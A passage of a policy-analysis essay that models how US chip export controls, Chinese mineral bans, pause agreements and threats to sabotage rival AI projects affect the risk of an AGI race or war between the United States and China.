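The chip controls seem closest to the third row. Trump has suggested the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That ties relief to the chip's age rather than to anything China does. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told reporters that the November summit would not change America's choice to compete with China, and one analyst expected Democrats in the new Congress to push for stricter controls. Chinese leaders therefore have little reason to expect a settlement to end the controls.

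However, US media reported that Trump put off tougher chip limits before the summit, so good relations do seem to bring China some benefit. A country that stopped racing would also need fewer advanced chips, so even permanent controls hurt it more if it races than if it slows down.

China's ban on mineral exports is closer to a conditional penalty. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the ban's new suspension ends at about the same time as the tariff deal. American officials therefore have reason to expect the ban to return if the deal collapses, which should make them less demanding. Other parts of China's controls are unconditional. General licensing rules still apply, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans sales to American military users.

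For the chip controls to work in the same way, the two countries would need an agreement that includes relief from them. They have set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The two governments also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so it gives the United States little reason to trade away its chip controls.

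Even a fully conditional penalty might not stop a race if it applies to only one country. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a simple game in which two countries choose whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

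With a penalty of 1.5 on B for racing, A still does better by racing whatever B does, and B still prefers racing, which leaves it 0.5, to being left behind with 0, so both race. A penalty of 2.5 makes B stop, but A then races alone. If both countries face a penalty of 1.5, neither wants to be the first to race, so mutual restraint can last, but so can a race that has already begun. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that ranking because they think racing is bad even for the winner.

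### How much does the United States gain from China's loss?

Many supporters of a compute lead care mainly about relative position. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want "a shift in relative progress" toward democracies rather than a faster build-up everywhere. They argue that catastrophic accidents would be more likely if authoritarian governments led, because these governments suppress dissent and hide failures. The United States already had about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025.

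If each country values only its position relative to the other, the United States gains whatever China loses, and α is 1. The controls then work like weapons for A, so the United States can demand more and the risk stays the same.

In the contest, controls slow the race because both sides put in less effort, but they also make an agreement to end it less likely. When controls raise the follower's cost from 1.25 to 2, the follower loses 0.086 and the leader gains 0.136, so α is about 1.6. The leader then has less reason to make a deal. Suppose the leader makes the offer but can't observe some damage, between 0 and 0.6, that racing would do to the follower. The follower had the same problem in the talks between AI developers. The controls raise the leader's demand from 0.86 to 0.97, and talks fail 13% of the time instead of 9%.

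Chinese retaliation can lower the risk by offsetting what the United States gains from the controls. If controls cost B 0.1 in a conflict and give A 0.05, A demands 0.725 and the risk is 31.25%. If B can answer with a minerals ban that costs A 0.05, A's net gain is zero, so it demands 0.70 and the risk falls to 25%. This holds only if a settlement would end both measures. The exemption for American companies in the November rule raises the risk if those companies take over business that foreign data centres lose, because it makes the controls cheaper for the United States.

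### Who knows how much the controls hurt?

The damage from a chip ban depends on how many chips China has stockpiled, how many it can get through other countries and how good its own are. Chinese officials and companies know more about all three than American officials do. The controls are therefore unlikely to be a flat penalty.

For example, suppose B makes enough chips for itself if its cost of conflict is below 0.2. If its cost is higher, it depends on imports, and the controls add 0.2 to that cost. B's total cost is then equally likely to be between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.4 and 0.6. A's best demand is 0.90, which B accepts only if its cost is in the higher range. The risk of conflict rises from 37.5% to 50%. The controls add 0.1 to B's cost on average, but adding 0.1 regardless of B's original cost would have cut the risk to 25%.

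Each side may also misjudge the other's strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of AI capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore both expect to win a confrontation, which is more dangerous than uncertainty about costs alone.

The November rule could reduce the uncertainty by closing a route whose size American officials could only guess at. If neither government knows how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, the model gives no reason to expect the risk to rise. But if Chinese buyers know which shipments still get through and American officials don't, the risk may be higher than it would be without the rule.

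### Could a slow decline lead to war?

Chip controls weaken a country gradually. The chips it already owns keep working, but it falls further behind as its rival installs newer ones. China's chances in a future conflict could therefore fall by more than its chances today, and a declining side may prefer to fight now.

In the two-period example, where B gives the later period a weight of 0.9 and a war costs it 0.1, B would attack today only if it had at least a 58% chance of winning, even if it had no chance of winning later. A weak country would therefore not attack. China may not have such odds against the United States in general, but its leaders could believe they have them in a war near China's coast, such as one over Taiwan.

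AI might change the calculation by making the later prize much larger. Some people expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the rest of the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the dangers of that belief, especially if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others (a commitment problem).

To see how much the size of the prize matters, let it be worth V times as much later as it is today. The condition for B to attack, extended here from the earlier two-period model, becomes

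p1 + δV(p1 − p2) > 1 + (1 − δ)c.

Suppose B has a 40% chance of winning today. If V is 1, B never attacks. If V is 2, B attacks if its chance of winning later will fall below about 6%. If V is 5, the threshold is about 26%.

High costs of war can still prevent the attack. With V at 5 and a later chance of 10%, B attacks only if a war would cost it less than 1.2 times today's prize. A nuclear war would surely cost more than that, but B might expect a strike on a data centre to cost less if it believed the conflict would stay limited.

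Analysts disagree about whether V is so large. Rendall and colleagues report that some worry AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through, and so remove the enemy's ability to retaliate. Fearon argues in a 2025 RAND volume that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues reply to the sceptics that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

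These doubts about a decisive advantage only partly help the case for controls. If the advantage is smaller, China has less reason to attack, but keeping China behind also matters less.

### How much time do hardware controls buy?

A leading country might want to slow down for safety but worry that a rival would overtake it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long the leader could stop without being overtaken. In this model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Diffusion at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

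If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up and not six, because there is less and less left to copy as the gap closes. In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes an amount a of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a fraction d of whatever remains. A gap of size G then lasts for

ln(1 + dG/a)/d

months. The longer the follower has relied on copying, the more the last stretch slows it down.

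Gan then restricts the follower in three ways.

| Restriction on the follower | Time to catch up | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it safely can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Own research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

The second and third rows represent hardware controls, and the last row represents keeping algorithms secret. Hardware controls gain the leader little more than a month, because they don't affect what the follower copies.

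These are illustrative calibrations, not estimates for the United States and China. The model also fixes the follower's programme in advance, so it omits the strategic response at issue here, which is that the follower might work harder because of the controls. By a rough calculation with Gan's formula, the follower would cancel the 1.3 months gained by halving its growth if it raised its research speed by about a quarter. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so this would take a little over 50% more compute. A large domestic chip programme might supply that, though not quickly.

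Rules that slow only the leading country can make a catastrophe more likely. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed. It rises to 97% under a monthly limit on risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its systems become too dangerous, and to 87% under a rule that the leader's researchers may use only models several months old. Both rules would make the leader safer if it had no foreign rival. With a rival, they increase the risk because they slow the leader late in the race, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower, whose safety research is slower, can catch up.

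The timing matters, because a 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. But these figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country finishes. If the follower continues until it finishes too, the chance is 99% without the pause and 94% with it.

Controls could also affect an agreement to pause together. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed its research would catch up faster the later it started. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. In Gan's example, the two governments will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only until month 18.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start. Controls can therefore be useful even if the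 leader isn't trying to win, because a wide gap in compute gives it time to notice cheating and respond.

But the follower also has to want the agreement. Gan first assumes that each country would get half of the control over AI if the race resumed. If the leader would get 55% instead, the agreement holds only until month 10.8, and if it would get 60%, only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating. Chip controls would probably both widen the compute gap and raise the leader's share. Gan varies these separately, so the net effect on the agreement is unclear.

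If governments fear losing control of AI, a wider gap may also affect which countries race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two countries that are nearly level both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very bad. With a wider gap, the leader may find it rational to pause while the follower keeps racing to catch up. Controls could therefore allow the leader to be more careful without having the same effect on the follower. A pause by both is easier to sustain when winning matters less, which suggests that a promise to share the benefits of AI might do more to sustain one than a restriction on chips.

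### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a more direct way to raise the cost of racing, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival dominance, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking the project's data centres.

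In principle this is a conditional penalty, since a country can avoid it by not racing. It would also apply to both sides, so neither would gain bargaining power from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative.

Unlike a fine, sabotage also improves the attacker's position. If only one country is good at it, the threat works much like extra weapons for that country. The country making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. Suppose country A would lose half the prize if its rival succeeded, and sabotage would prevent that half the time. Sabotage then gains A a quarter of the prize on average, before counting the risk of war. If a war would be as bad for A as losing the whole prize, A will attack only if the chance of starting a war is below 25%.

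A similar problem appears in Gan's model, where the threat is to restart the race if the other side cheats. If the race is as dangerous as in the model's scenario, the leader would rather tolerate the cheating than restart the race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

A threat is also more effective when the target has something to lose. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. If cooperation were worth only 1.5, the chance of being caught would have to be 77%. Governments that rely on threats while offering little in return for restraint therefore need much better intelligence about each other's projects.

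Secrecy is a particular danger here. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already damaged its systems. In the running example, suppose A has secretly cut B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.4. If B knew, A would demand more, but B would still refuse 37.5% of the time. If B instead believes its chance is still 0.5, and does not take A's larger demand as a warning, A demands 0.70 and B refuses 50% of the time.
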